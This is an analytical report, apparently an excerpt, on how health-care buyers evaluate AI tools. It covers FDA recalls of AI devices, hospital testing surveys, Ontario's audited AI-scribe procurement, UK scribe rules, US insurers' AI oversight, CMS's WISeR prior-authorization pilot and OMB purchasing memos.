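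The Davis physicians went further by rating the danger of each error in 356 drafts, but they too were judging their own visits. If a physician forgot that a patient had mentioned chest pain, and the scribe left it out, neither study would have recorded an error. Economic theory predicts that vendors will neglect mistakes that are serious and easy to overlook. These studies can't test this prediction, because their methods would miss the same mistakes.

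The UCLA researchers weren't selling a scribe, but they still measured time more carefully than errors. Vendors benefit from this emphasis, though cost and convenience are enough to explain it. A large public buyer can pay for a direct comparison of products, as Ontario did when it tested scribes for its doctors, but most hospitals can't spread the cost that way.

### Recalls of cleared devices

The FDA publishes recalls of AI tools that count as medical devices, so researchers can check whether products that had less testing are recalled more often.

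Nearly all AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. As *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains, the manufacturer has to show only that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and doesn't have to test it prospectively on patients.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to the FDA's recall database. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. Wrong diagnoses or measurements led to 109 of the recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. After adjusting for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled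 as devices with it. A Johns Hopkins University award paid for part of the work. Lee and colleagues disclosed that one author had received grants for other work from Johnson & Johnson, which makes medical devices, and that another had worked unpaid on studies with an AI diagnostics company.

Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products sooner. The smaller public companies fit that explanation best, since 97 percent of their recalled devices had no clinical validation, compared with 40 percent at private companies.

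Another, more innocent explanation is that recalls depend on somebody discovering a fault, and a large company has more customers to discover one and more staff to handle the complaint. A start-up with an equally bad product and ten customers might never hear about the problem. The federal health department also told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

A second study also links recalls to missing clinical evidence, but more weakly. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8 percent of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent of those with one. The gap narrowed considerably after the researchers accounted for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology device that combined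 software with hardware, they estimated a 4.9 percent chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7 percent with one, and the margins of error overlapped heavily.

Hardware seems to have mattered more to recalls than whether a device had a clinical study. Manufacturers recalled 12 percent of devices that combined software with equipment and 2 percent of software-only devices. A buyer can reasonably treat a missing clinical study as a warning sign, but these results don't show that requiring one would cut recalls by two thirds.

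Both studies cover only devices that the FDA has authorised, so neither can help a hospital choose a scribe or a built-in EHR alert. Neither count would include the failure of the original Epic Sepsis Model, which missed two thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan.

### How many hospitals test for themselves

Because results vary so much between hospitals, nearly every study of the Epic model recommends local validation, in which each hospital tests the tool on its own patients. The best evidence on how many hospitals do this comes from an annual survey of hospital information technology that the American Hospital Association runs with some federal funding.

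Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals in 2023. They found that 65 percent used predictive models, and 79 percent of those got them from their EHR vendor. Of the hospitals using models, 61 percent had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent had tested for bias. About a quarter of all US hospitals were therefore using predictive models they had not tested for accuracy on their own data (0.65 × 0.39).

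ONC later published figures from the 2024 survey, when 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI. The agency separated hospitals that had tested most or all of their models from those that had tested only some.

| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
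| Tested most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |

Measured the same way, the share of hospitals that tested any of their models for accuracy barely changed between 2023 and 2024, but those that already tested began to cover more of their models. Nong and colleagues' figure of 61 percent for 2023 appears to count only hospitals that tested most or all of their models, so it probably can't be compared directly with the 82 percent for 2024.

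Even these figures are probably too high. The survey usually goes to a hospital's chief information officer, who may not want to admit to a federal agency that nobody checks the software. In 2024, 82 percent of hospitals reported some testing of their models and 15 percent said they didn't know whether anyone had tested them for accuracy, so only about 3 percent said they did none. Only about half of hospitals answered the survey. The researchers weighted the results to represent hospitals of different sizes and types, but they couldn't correct for careful hospitals being more likely to answer.

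The survey also doesn't show how good the tests were. A hospital that ran a silent trial on 200,000 visits and one that skimmed 50 charts could both say they had evaluated a model. The published results don't show how many hospitals switched a model off after it did badly.

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same 2024 survey to measure how many hospitals tested most or all of their predictive models for accuracy, tested them for bias, and monitored their results after installation. They found that 47 percent did all three and 33 percent did none. Their rates for each kind of test are a few points lower than ONC's, probably because they also counted hospitals whose models run outside the EHR.

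Two of the three researchers worked at ONC. In December 2025, they warned that some hospitals that had adopted generative AI quickly might not be well equipped to help oversee it, and that this made it more important for developers to ensure their products were safe. A hospital that tests nothing has the greatest need for the vendor's own account of its tool, but ONC proposed that same month to stop requiring one by abolishing the model card.

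### Which hospitals test, and what they buy next

In 2023, hospitals were more likely to test locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. ONC found a similar pattern in 2024. Small, rural and independent hospitals tested less, as did critical access hospitals, which are small and far from other hospitals.

Money and expertise explain much of this. A hospital that employs data scientists can both build a model and test one. But hospitals that build their own models also have no vendor's figures to rely on. Some others may skip testing because a large EHR company has vouched for the product, though the survey can't distinguish this from a shortage of staff. Hospitals that use the market-leading EHR vendor, whose assurances should carry the most weight, were more likely to test than hospitals that use its competitors, which counts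 against reliance on vendors' assurances as a general explanation.

Small independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI. In 2024, 37 percent of independent hospitals had any, compared with 86 percent of hospitals in larger systems. This limits the harm for now, but the gap is narrower for generative AI, which writes text and includes scribes.

In 2024, 31.5 percent of hospitals had generative AI in their EHR, and another 25 percent planned to have it within a year. Among these two groups, Everson and colleagues found that hospitals that did all three kinds of checks on their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to already have generative AI than hospitals that did only one, after adjusting for other differences. The most thorough testers seem to have waited, but hospitals that did no checks were also slower than those that did one, so caution can't be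 the only reason for delay.

A hospital's EHR vendor strongly influenced how early it adopted generative AI. Nearly half of Epic's hospital customers already used it, compared with 16 percent of Oracle's. Everson and colleagues concluded that adoption may depend more on a hospital's EHR vendor and budget than on its ability to test what it buys.

Hospitals then adopted generative AI faster than they had planned. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77 percent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025 and 73 percent used AI scribes. Critical access hospitals still lagged on predictive AI, but after adjusting for other characteristics, they were about as likely as other hospitals to use generative AI. Scribes have therefore reached many of the hospitals least likely to test their software. The study reports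 how many hospitals use these tools and who supplies them, but not how many have checked a scribe's notes for errors.

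## An audited purchase: AI note-taking software in Ontario

Ontario, Canada's most populous province, tested AI scribes on behalf of its clinicians. Its procurement agency, Supply Ontario, asked companies to bid for a place on a list of approved scribes. The list took effect in April 2025 with 20 vendors. Doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists can buy from the list or elsewhere.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how those vendors qualified. Staff of the auditor general, Shelley Spence, read the bidding documents, the vendors' submissions and the evaluators' comments, so the report shows what the province knew when it approved the products. Spence did not test any scribes.

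### A signature, then a score

In the first stage, vendors attested that their AI scribes met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Those that did went on to the second stage. A vendor with an unsafe product can sign an attestation as easily as one with a safe product unless somebody later checks it, so the province learned very little from this stage about which products were safe.

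In the second stage, evaluators scored each bid out of 530.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
| System security controls | 63 | 45 |
| Threat and privacy risk assessments | 10 | 3 |
| SOC 2 report on data controls | 20 | 7 |
| Accepting the province's contract | 53 | 47 |
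| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 43 |
| Business, including training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

Local owners, local partners and a headquarters in Ontario could earn a vendor nearly eight times as many points as accurate notes.

A vendor needed 371 points to be approved, with no minimum on any criterion. A bidder could therefore score zero for accuracy, bias and all three security rows and still reach

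530 − 20 − 10 − 63 − 10 − 20 = 407

A bidder with no domestic presence could reach exactly 371 (530 − 159), but only with full marks on everything else.

Real bids were probably less lopsided, but the average scores show a similar pattern. If the average approved vendor had scored zero for accuracy, bias, risk assessments and a SOC 2 report, it would still have passed with 377 points. Without its points for domestic presence, it would have had 269 and failed by 102.

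Multinationals could still qualify through a local subsidiary. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe Vendor of Record (VOR) program created for Ontario doctors* (2025) lists the original 20 vendors, which included the Canadian arm of 3M's health care business, now called Solventum. Microsoft, Abridge and Suki were not on the list, though they may not have bid.

Ontario did score vendors on safety, but it gave much more weight to protecting patients' data than to the accuracy of the notes. Privacy and security together were worth 213 points, or 40 percent of the total. Accuracy and bias were worth 30 points, although a few of the points for clinical format also depended on whether a vendor monitored its accuracy.

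### Two simulated consultations

For the accuracy test, Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The bidders ran the recordings through their software and sent back the notes, with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from Ontario Health (a provincial agency) and OntarioMD (which helps doctors adopt digital tools) then assessed the notes.

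In tests, the software from all 20 vendors that the province went on to approve made errors in its notes. Twelve of the products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine hallucinated, in some cases adding blood tests or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. One invented statement was "no masses found", which another doctor might later take as the result of a real examination. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

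These figures count vendors, so they don't mean that scribes get the drug wrong in 60 percent of consultations. Every vendor worked from the same recordings, so one unclear drug name could have led most of them to make an error. Two consultations are also far too few to estimate an error rate.

The test may have overstated the products' accuracy, because the vendors produced the notes offline. Suppose a scribe writes a clean note half the time. With one attempt at each recording, it has a 25 percent chance of producing two clean notes. If the vendor runs each recording four times and sends the best result, the chance rises to 88 percent, or (1 − 0.5⁴)². This would arguably not break the promise that nobody had edited the notes. The auditor did not report that any vendor did this, and the results suggest that many made little effort to select the best note, since anyone who listened to the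 recording could have spotted the wrong drug. McLeod's live demonstrations avoided this problem.

The auditor's report describes the tests as part of the procurement. The province's evaluators had therefore already recorded these errors when the province approved the vendors, and the vendors had not concealed them. *Scaling Up* (2026), the C.D. Howe Institute's summary of a meeting at which the auditor spoke, instead describes the tests as taking place after the procurement.

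### Documents that never arrived

Bidders also had to supply security documents or say when they could provide them. All 20 approved vendors declared that they had the necessary documents, but 11 supplied neither a SOC report nor the ISO 27001 or HITRUST certificate that the province accepted instead. Five supplied no threat or privacy risk assessments.

When a vendor did send a SOC 2 report, evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and whether it noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered AI-specific risks. They took the vendors' word that patient data stayed in Canada. Vendors had to describe their processes for dealing with bias but did not have to send any test results.

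More than half of these vendors offered no outside evidence of their security, contrary to economic theory's first prediction. The scoring helps explain why, since a vendor without a SOC 2 report lost at most 20 points and could make them up elsewhere.

Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, the public page for the list, states that vendors "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification", which is hard to reconcile with the auditor's count. The page may describe newer rules, since the list has grown to 29 vendors and Supply Ontario told the auditor that all scribe contracts now require an annual SOC 2 report. But a doctor who read the page would reasonably assume that every vendor had passed an outside security audit before joining the list.

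Two family doctors who use AI scribes argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that the province's reliance on vendors' own statements matters more than the scribes' hallucinations. They have a point, because a doctor might notice an invented blood test but can't inspect a vendor's servers.

Vescera (2026) reported in *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website* that the website of one approved scribe, ADGScribe, carried testimonials from doctors who appear not to exist. The testimonials don't show whether the scribe's notes are accurate, but an evaluator could have looked up the doctors' names in a few minutes.

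### How the province and others replied

Supply Ontario refused to give accuracy, bias and security more weight in future purchases. It said the mandatory and scored criteria together already gave them enough. That argument is unconvincing for accuracy, because vendors met the mandatory criteria by attesting that they did.

A better defence, in line with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, would be that a test with two recordings is too noisy to be given much weight. If accuracy had been worth 159 points, one mumbled drug name might have decided who got onto the list. But the province could have used 20 recordings, cutting the variance due to chance to roughly a tenth, and then given the result more weight.

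Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future, though their effect will depend on how high it sets them. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy, so a minimum of 15 would have excluded at least one of them, while a minimum of 5 might have excluded none. Supply Ontario also agreed to require results from bias tests. The auditor wanted live demonstrations to be mandatory, and Supply Ontario said it agreed but promised only to "consider" them. They are clearly practical, since Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded body, used them in a later programme that offered scribes to up to 10,000 clinicians, according to the C.D. Howe Institute.

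Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that doctors make the final decisions, that the errors arose in testing, not in real use, and that scribes save doctors about five hours a week (CP24, *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing*, 2026). His point about testing is weak, because a scribe that records the wrong drug in a simulated consultation may well do so in a real one.

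His point about doctors is stronger. A doctor who has just prescribed a drug is well placed to notice the wrong name in the note. But the software didn't have to make doctors confirm that they had checked, and OntarioMD had only issued guidelines telling them to check. Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026), in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, object that clinical review does not guarantee accuracy, and that even a low failure rate matters across so many visits. Clinicians in the Infoway programme have used scribes in more than 11.5 million visits. If, for illustration, 1 draft in 100 named the wrong drug and doctors caught 95 percent of those mistakes, 5,750 wrong notes would remain.

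The auditor recommended that AI scribes require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note. This has the same weakness as the vendors' declarations, since a tired doctor can confirm a note without reading it. A confirmation would also make it easier to blame the doctor for errors afterwards.

In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), health care consultant Will Falk objected that the tests concerned "2024-era" scribes, which everyone in the industry already knew hallucinated. He is probably right that the error counts are out of date. But the vendors' approval lasts until April 2028, and they can replace the underlying model several times before then. If scribes change that quickly, the province needs to test them again, since the yearly SOC 2 reports will cover data controls rather than the accuracy of notes.

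Falk also warned that without a formal programme, clinicians would turn to consumer tools that nobody manages. The auditor's report describes an example from September 2024, before the list existed. An unapproved transcription tool used by a former hospital employee recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Even a list of poorly tested tools may be safer than leaving clinicians to find their own.

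### What England asks for

The auditor cited the UK as an example of stricter rules. In April 2025 NHS England had told health care organisations to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class. Her example was out of date less than three months after her report. On 29 July 2026 the MHRA, the UK's medical device regulator, published guidance that scribes are not medical devices if they only transcribe and summarise consultations for a clinician to review.

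NHS England changed its registry of scribe suppliers the same day. The earlier notice, *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), had required evidence of Class I registration. The revised notice, published under the same title, drops Class I registration from the list of things suppliers must demonstrate, although the introduction still mentions it.

The change removed less outside scrutiny than it might seem. Only devices in Class IIa and above need certification by an outside body, so Class I registration never meant that anyone had independently tested a scribe's notes. But device law no longer requires the makers of simple scribes to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the regulator, as manufacturers of medical devices must.

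Whether a scribe counts as a medical device under the new rule also depends heavily on how it is marketed. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives the example of two scribes that work identically. One vendor says its product summarises consultations, while the other claims that its product "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". Only the second is a medical device. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* criticises this reliance on what manufacturers say their products are for. The rule could discourage exaggerated claims, but it could also discourage vendors from publicising good evidence of better outcomes.

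In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), techUK, the technology industry's trade body, welcomed the guidance. That doesn't show that vendors brought the guidance about, and NHS England says clinicians and patient safety advocates contributed to it.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* still sets requirements for both supplier and buyer. The supplier must complete a standard assessment of digital health products and a clinical safety case, which is a written, evidence-based argument that the product is safe. The hospital or practice must appoint a clinical safety officer, write its own safety case and keep a log of hazards. It must also make sure that users approve the scribe's output before anyone acts on it, and confirm that the scribe works for people with different accents. Suppliers must meet their requirements even during a pilot, which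 can last up to four months.

The guidance also tells buyers to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, which would have helped the hospital at Davis.

England has no central accuracy test. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* listed 30 suppliers in October 2026. Suppliers demonstrate their products in pre-recorded videos of up to three minutes each, which are even easier to stage than Ontario's offline test. Ontario at least had medical professionals assess the notes, whereas England leaves that to local organisations, and a small practice may struggle to do it.

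### Whose priorities were these?

Ontario's scoring strongly favoured local companies, but the auditor does not mention any vendor helping to design it. According to the auditor, Supply Ontario designed the scoring in consultation with OntarioMD, Ontario Health and the Ministry of Health. OntarioMD's chief medical officer said in 2025 that family doctors had helped develop every criterion.

Bidders could earn 53 points by accepting the province's contract without changes, a criterion vendors would have been unlikely to include if they had controlled the process. The 159 points for domestic presence look more like industrial policy, with the province using its purchasing power to support local business. Keeping patient data in Canada can't explain those points, because the privacy criterion already covered that.

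The auditor did not investigate lobbying, so her report cannot rule out vendor influence. It does show how a buyer's choices can increase the influence of vendors' commercial interests. Wherever the province accepted a declaration instead of evidence, a vendor could overstate its product's safety with little risk. The vendor profiles that Supply Ontario publishes also allow unsupported marketing claims. One profile describes the vendor's scribe as "100% Ontario-Built" and says it helps reduce errors, but gives no error rate.

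The audit also can't show that a better checklist would have produced a safer list. The auditor published average scores only for the winning vendors, so it is unclear whether more accurate scribes lost because they came from elsewhere. If every scribe on the market made similar mistakes, giving accuracy more weight would have changed little, and a strict minimum accuracy score might have left the list nearly empty. Even then, individual test results would have helped doctors choose. Eight of the 20 approved scribes recorded no wrong drugs, but the auditor did not name them in the report.

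## Insurers and the US government as buyers

Ontario could write its own checklist because it was choosing scribes for a whole province. Large US insurers and federal agencies have at least as much bargaining power, so vendors that want their business have to accept many of their terms. But that power protects patients only if the buyer uses it on their behalf, and a wrongful refusal of care hurts the patient more than the buyer.

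### What state regulators ask of insurers

States regulate most private insurance in the US, and their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC's model bulletin of December 2023, which about half the states have adopted, holds an insurer responsible for decisions it makes with AI, whether it built the system or bought it. Under the bulletin, an insurer buying AI should first investigate the vendor and, where it can, get contract terms on audits and on cooperation with regulators' inquiries. A right to see an outside auditor's report is enough, even if the insurer can't examine the system itself, and the vendor may have chosen and paid that auditor.

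The bulletin relies on insurers because state regulators have little direct authority over software companies. This works well when the insurer has its own reasons to press the vendor. A home insurer loses money if it misprices houses, so it will probably test a pricing model carefully. But a health insurer may save money when its software wrongly refuses treatment, so it may have less reason to press the vendor.

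In separate surveys by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, 88 percent of car insurers, 70 percent of home insurers and 58 percent of life insurers used AI, planned to use it or were exploring it. In a more recent survey of 93 health insurers, 84 percent were already using it. Crowell's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) lists fraud detection and prior authorization among the purposes. Most of the health insurers reported having principles for governing AI, but nearly a third reportedly did not test their models regularly for bias. Like the hospital surveys, these surveys rely on the companies' own answers.

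Regulators have since built a questionnaire that goes further. Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* describes its four parts, which cover how much AI the insurer uses, how it governs the risks, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind them. Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began testing it in March 2026. *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, by Hilton, reported that insurers' trade groups had heavily criticised the questionnaire before the trial began.

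By August, NAIC had renamed the questionnaire the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, according to its *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). The trial was due to run through September. The working group planned two rounds of public comment, and NAIC aimed to adopt a final version at its autumn meeting (NAIC, 2026), which was scheduled for 14 to 17 November in Dallas.

Regulators could learn a lot about vendors from the supplement, since several insurers may describe the same product. Other buyers will learn much less, because states are relying on their examination powers to keep the answers confidential, according to Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*. Confidentiality makes insurers more willing to be frank, but an insurer choosing a vendor won't find out if a regulator has already seen the product fail elsewhere.

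Several states also regulate how insurers refuse care. Arizona requires a medical director to use independent judgement on each prior authorization denial, and Maryland and Nebraska forbid insurers to refuse care based solely on an algorithm's decision. These laws govern who makes the decision, so an insurer can comply without measuring how often its software is wrong. The federal government has chosen the same safeguard, human involvement in denials, for its own experiment with prior authorization.

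### Paying vendors out of the savings

Original Medicare, the part of the programme that the government runs directly, has traditionally required prior authorization for only a short list of services. On 1 January 2026 CMS, the agency that administers Medicare, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. In each of six states, one technology company uses AI and its own clinicians to review requests for 13 kinds of service, such as epidural steroid injections, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis.

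CMS argues that refusing an unnecessary operation protects the patient as well as the taxpayer, because the operation can cause pain, bleeding and infection. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the pilot excludes emergency care and services that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed.

Doctors don't have to ask in advance. If they don't, the vendor reviews the claim after treatment and before Medicare pays it, so the doctor risks not being paid.

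The vendors earn money only from refusals. CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide* sets out the calculation for each refused request, which amounts to

payment = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × q

B is what Medicare typically spends in that area when a patient receives the service. The discount, d, is the share of claims for the service that Medicare was already refusing as medically unnecessary in 2025, since the vendor can't take credit for those. The vendor's share is 25 percent, and q adjusts it for quality. Early accounts, such as EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), put the share lower, with EFF's giving a maximum of 20 percent. The two figures may describe the share before and after deductions.

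Suppose Medicare typically spends $8,000 on a procedure and was already refusing 5 percent of claims for it. A vendor with the maximum quality score receives 8,000 × 0.95 × 0.25, or $1,900, for each refusal that stands, and nothing for approving a request, however quickly and correctly.

The quality score measures how promptly the vendor decides and whether CMS audits find that its decisions match Medicare's coverage rules. CMS presents the score as one of the main protections against wrongful refusals. But a low score reduces payments by only 5 to 10 percent, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that obtained CMS's reporting guide through a lawsuit. In the example, the largest reduction lowers the payment from $1,900 to $1,710. A vendor can make up for that by issuing 11 percent more refusals that stand (1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11).

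CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists other protections. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and the vendor bears the cost of each new review. CMS pays the vendor at most once per patient for a given service. The vendor loses that payment if a resubmission within 120 days succeeds, or if the doctor or patient wins an appeal.

These rules weaken the incentive but don't remove it. Suppose a doctor has an 80 percent chance of getting a doubtful request approved on a second try. If the vendor refuses the request the first time, its expected payment is 20 percent of $1,900, or $380. A second review might cost the vendor $100, so it would still gain $280 on average if every doctor resubmitted, and more if some gave up. The threat of expulsion is probably a stronger deterrent, because CMS can remove a vendor with a high rate of inaccurate decisions, ending all its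 income from the pilot.

GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) notes that CMS pays Medicare's usual contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they earn no more by refusing. They also have little reason to look hard for waste, which is presumably why CMS wanted to try another arrangement. Under the new arrangement, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, CMS has attached a high reward to refusals, which it can count, and almost none to approving everybody who qualifies, which is harder to judge.

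GAO's decision was about a different problem. It concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it.

### Denials, delays and CMS's demands

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 and has published two sets of records, about 1,000 pages in September and more than 800 in October. EFF opposes the pilot, but most of the documents come from CMS or its contractors.

Two of the vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health, which covers Washington state, refused more requests than it approved, although the programme is meant to speed up legitimate care. These figures don't show that most of the refusals were wrong, because a vendor may also refuse a request over missing paperwork, and doctors' offices were new to the forms. But a refusal over paperwork delays care for a patient in pain just as much as any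 other refusal.

Delays were common too. CMS expected an answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. On a feedback form about Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, staff at several practices described patients crying in pain while they waited, though such forms mostly attract people with complaints. A Democratic senator published a more systematic survey of 16 Washington hospitals. It found that approval alone now took four to eight weeks, whereas before the pilot patients had usually had the procedure itself within about two.

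CMS wrote to four of the six vendors between January and March. Hanson's Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, summarised the letters. TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* had described what each company advertised before the launch.

| Vendor and state | What it advertised | What CMS complained of |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Health, Texas | Automates up to 90% of requests | No letter released |
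| Genzeon, New Jersey | Bots and AI agents, with human oversight | 459 cases without a decision letter, some 23 days old |
| Humata Health, Oklahoma | "Built for yes", with no automatic denials | No letter released |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Automates the whole process | Online portal still not working on 5 February, a month late |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Retrieving and coding medical records | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of denials |
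| Zyter, Arizona | AI built into the intake of requests | No decision letters sent at all |

Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed start and said its technical problems hadn't affected clinical reviews. CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments, and later required a corrective action plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) points out that the action against Virtix concerned lateness, not the accuracy of its AI.

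CMS was supervising its vendors within weeks, but nearly all the problems it raised were visible from outside, such as a broken portal or a missing letter. Doctors notice these at once and call their senators. The main exception is the March letter to Virtix about its denials, and even then CMS was responding to complaints.

Innovaccer's case also shows that vendors don't always hide their faults. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it hadn't had time to test it fully with doctors. It proposed to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, though this would earn it nothing. It said it had no alternative because CMS had refused to postpone the start, and CMS went ahead on schedule.

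CMS had 66 companies to choose from for the six places. It asked applicants for experience with similar technology and an ability to apply Medicare's rules. EFF requested any tests of the vendors' systems for accuracy, bias or hallucinations, but its list of the documents released so far includes only applications, contracts, audit procedures, status reports and similar records. CMS is still releasing documents, so such tests may yet appear.

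### The Texas approval rates

The most quoted evidence about the software itself comes from Texas, where officials said that 62 percent of requests were approved at first and 84 percent after human review, according to EFF's complaint, which cites the Washington Post. Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Original Medicare, approves more than 92 percent of requests.

EFF treats this as a sign that AI is denying too much care, but the software may not have denied any requests. It may have approved 62 of every 100 by itself and passed the other 38 to clinicians, who then approved 22 of them, or 58 percent. In that case, the software is a poor guide to which requests deserve refusal, and patients depend heavily on the clinicians who review the rest.

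The final refusal rate of 16 percent is still about twice that of Medicare Advantage. But CMS picked these services because it suspected overuse, so even perfect reviewers would probably refuse more of them than of an ordinary mix of services. An approval rate therefore can't show whether the vendors' decisions are right. CMS could answer that question by publishing how many of the refusals its auditors would have approved.

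CMS answers the charge that machines are refusing care by saying on its website that "all recommendations for non-payment are determined by appropriately licensed clinicians" (quoted by Crowell). This is a real restriction on the vendors, and the Texas figures appear to show that it changed the outcome for more than a fifth of requests.

Requiring clinicians to sign off on refusals in WISeR is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the clinicians work for the vendor, whose income depends on refusals, and a signature doesn't show how carefully anybody looked. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of some 300,000 claims that they refused with the help of an automated system. Cigna disputed the account and described the system as simple sorting software for routine claims. Judging the safeguard in WISeR would require knowing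 how long the clinicians take, whether they see the software's recommendation first, and how often they overrule its approvals and its refusals.

Accounts also differ on how much the AI matters. In Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*, an engineer says that CMS employees were making the final decisions and the technology was doing little. But according to CMS's own guide, the vendors issue the decisions. When the outlet asked about refusals, Humata's chief executive referred it to CMS for the overall figures.

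Officials defend prior authorization as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients called the pilot "horrendous" in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to end the pilot. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it a month earlier, but the spending bill stalled, and the stopgap law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December. CMS's planning document of June 2025 listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the services it might add later. A delayed decision about an air ambulance could do much more harm than a delayed decision about knee treatment.

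### What federal purchasing rules ask vendors to document

WISeR's vendors signed participation agreements, which GAO contrasts with the traditional way of acquiring services. This makes it unclear how far the government's ordinary rules for buying AI apply to them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees federal agencies, set those rules in two memoranda.

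The OMB memo M-25-22, issued in April 2025, covers AI purchases other than national security systems and common commercial products that include some AI. Its terms are largely meant to keep the agency in control. Vendors may not use non-public government data to train commercial models without explicit consent. Contracts should let the agency test and monitor the system and move its data and models elsewhere. Agencies should also ask for notice before the vendor adds new AI features.

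A companion memorandum, M-25-21, sets requirements for what OMB calls high-impact AI, such as systems that affect people's health or access to benefits. The agency must test the system before use, assess its likely effects on the public and keep monitoring it, and the vendor must supply the information the agency needs to do this. These requirements are stricter than anything the federal government now requires of a hospital buying an EHR alert. However, agencies can waive them in some circumstances, and the agency that wants the system also judges the test.

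The second memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, applies to large language models and carries out President Trump's executive order against "woke AI". It requires models to be "unbiased", which it defines by two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model is a nonpartisan tool, and its developer has not deliberately built partisan or ideological judgements into its answers.

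OMB's meaning of "unbiased" differs from the one in the federal model card that ONC has just abolished, which covered whether a tool worked equally well for different groups of patients. An AI scribe in a veterans' hospital could satisfy both of OMB's principles and still omit more symptoms from the notes of patients with strong accents. Its vendor could truthfully call it unbiased under the contract, but a doctor would probably misunderstand the word.

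At a minimum, the vendor must provide its acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies that want more can ask for details of the model's training, the developer's instructions to it and its scores on bias tests. OMB advises agencies not to demand highly sensitive material such as the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour).

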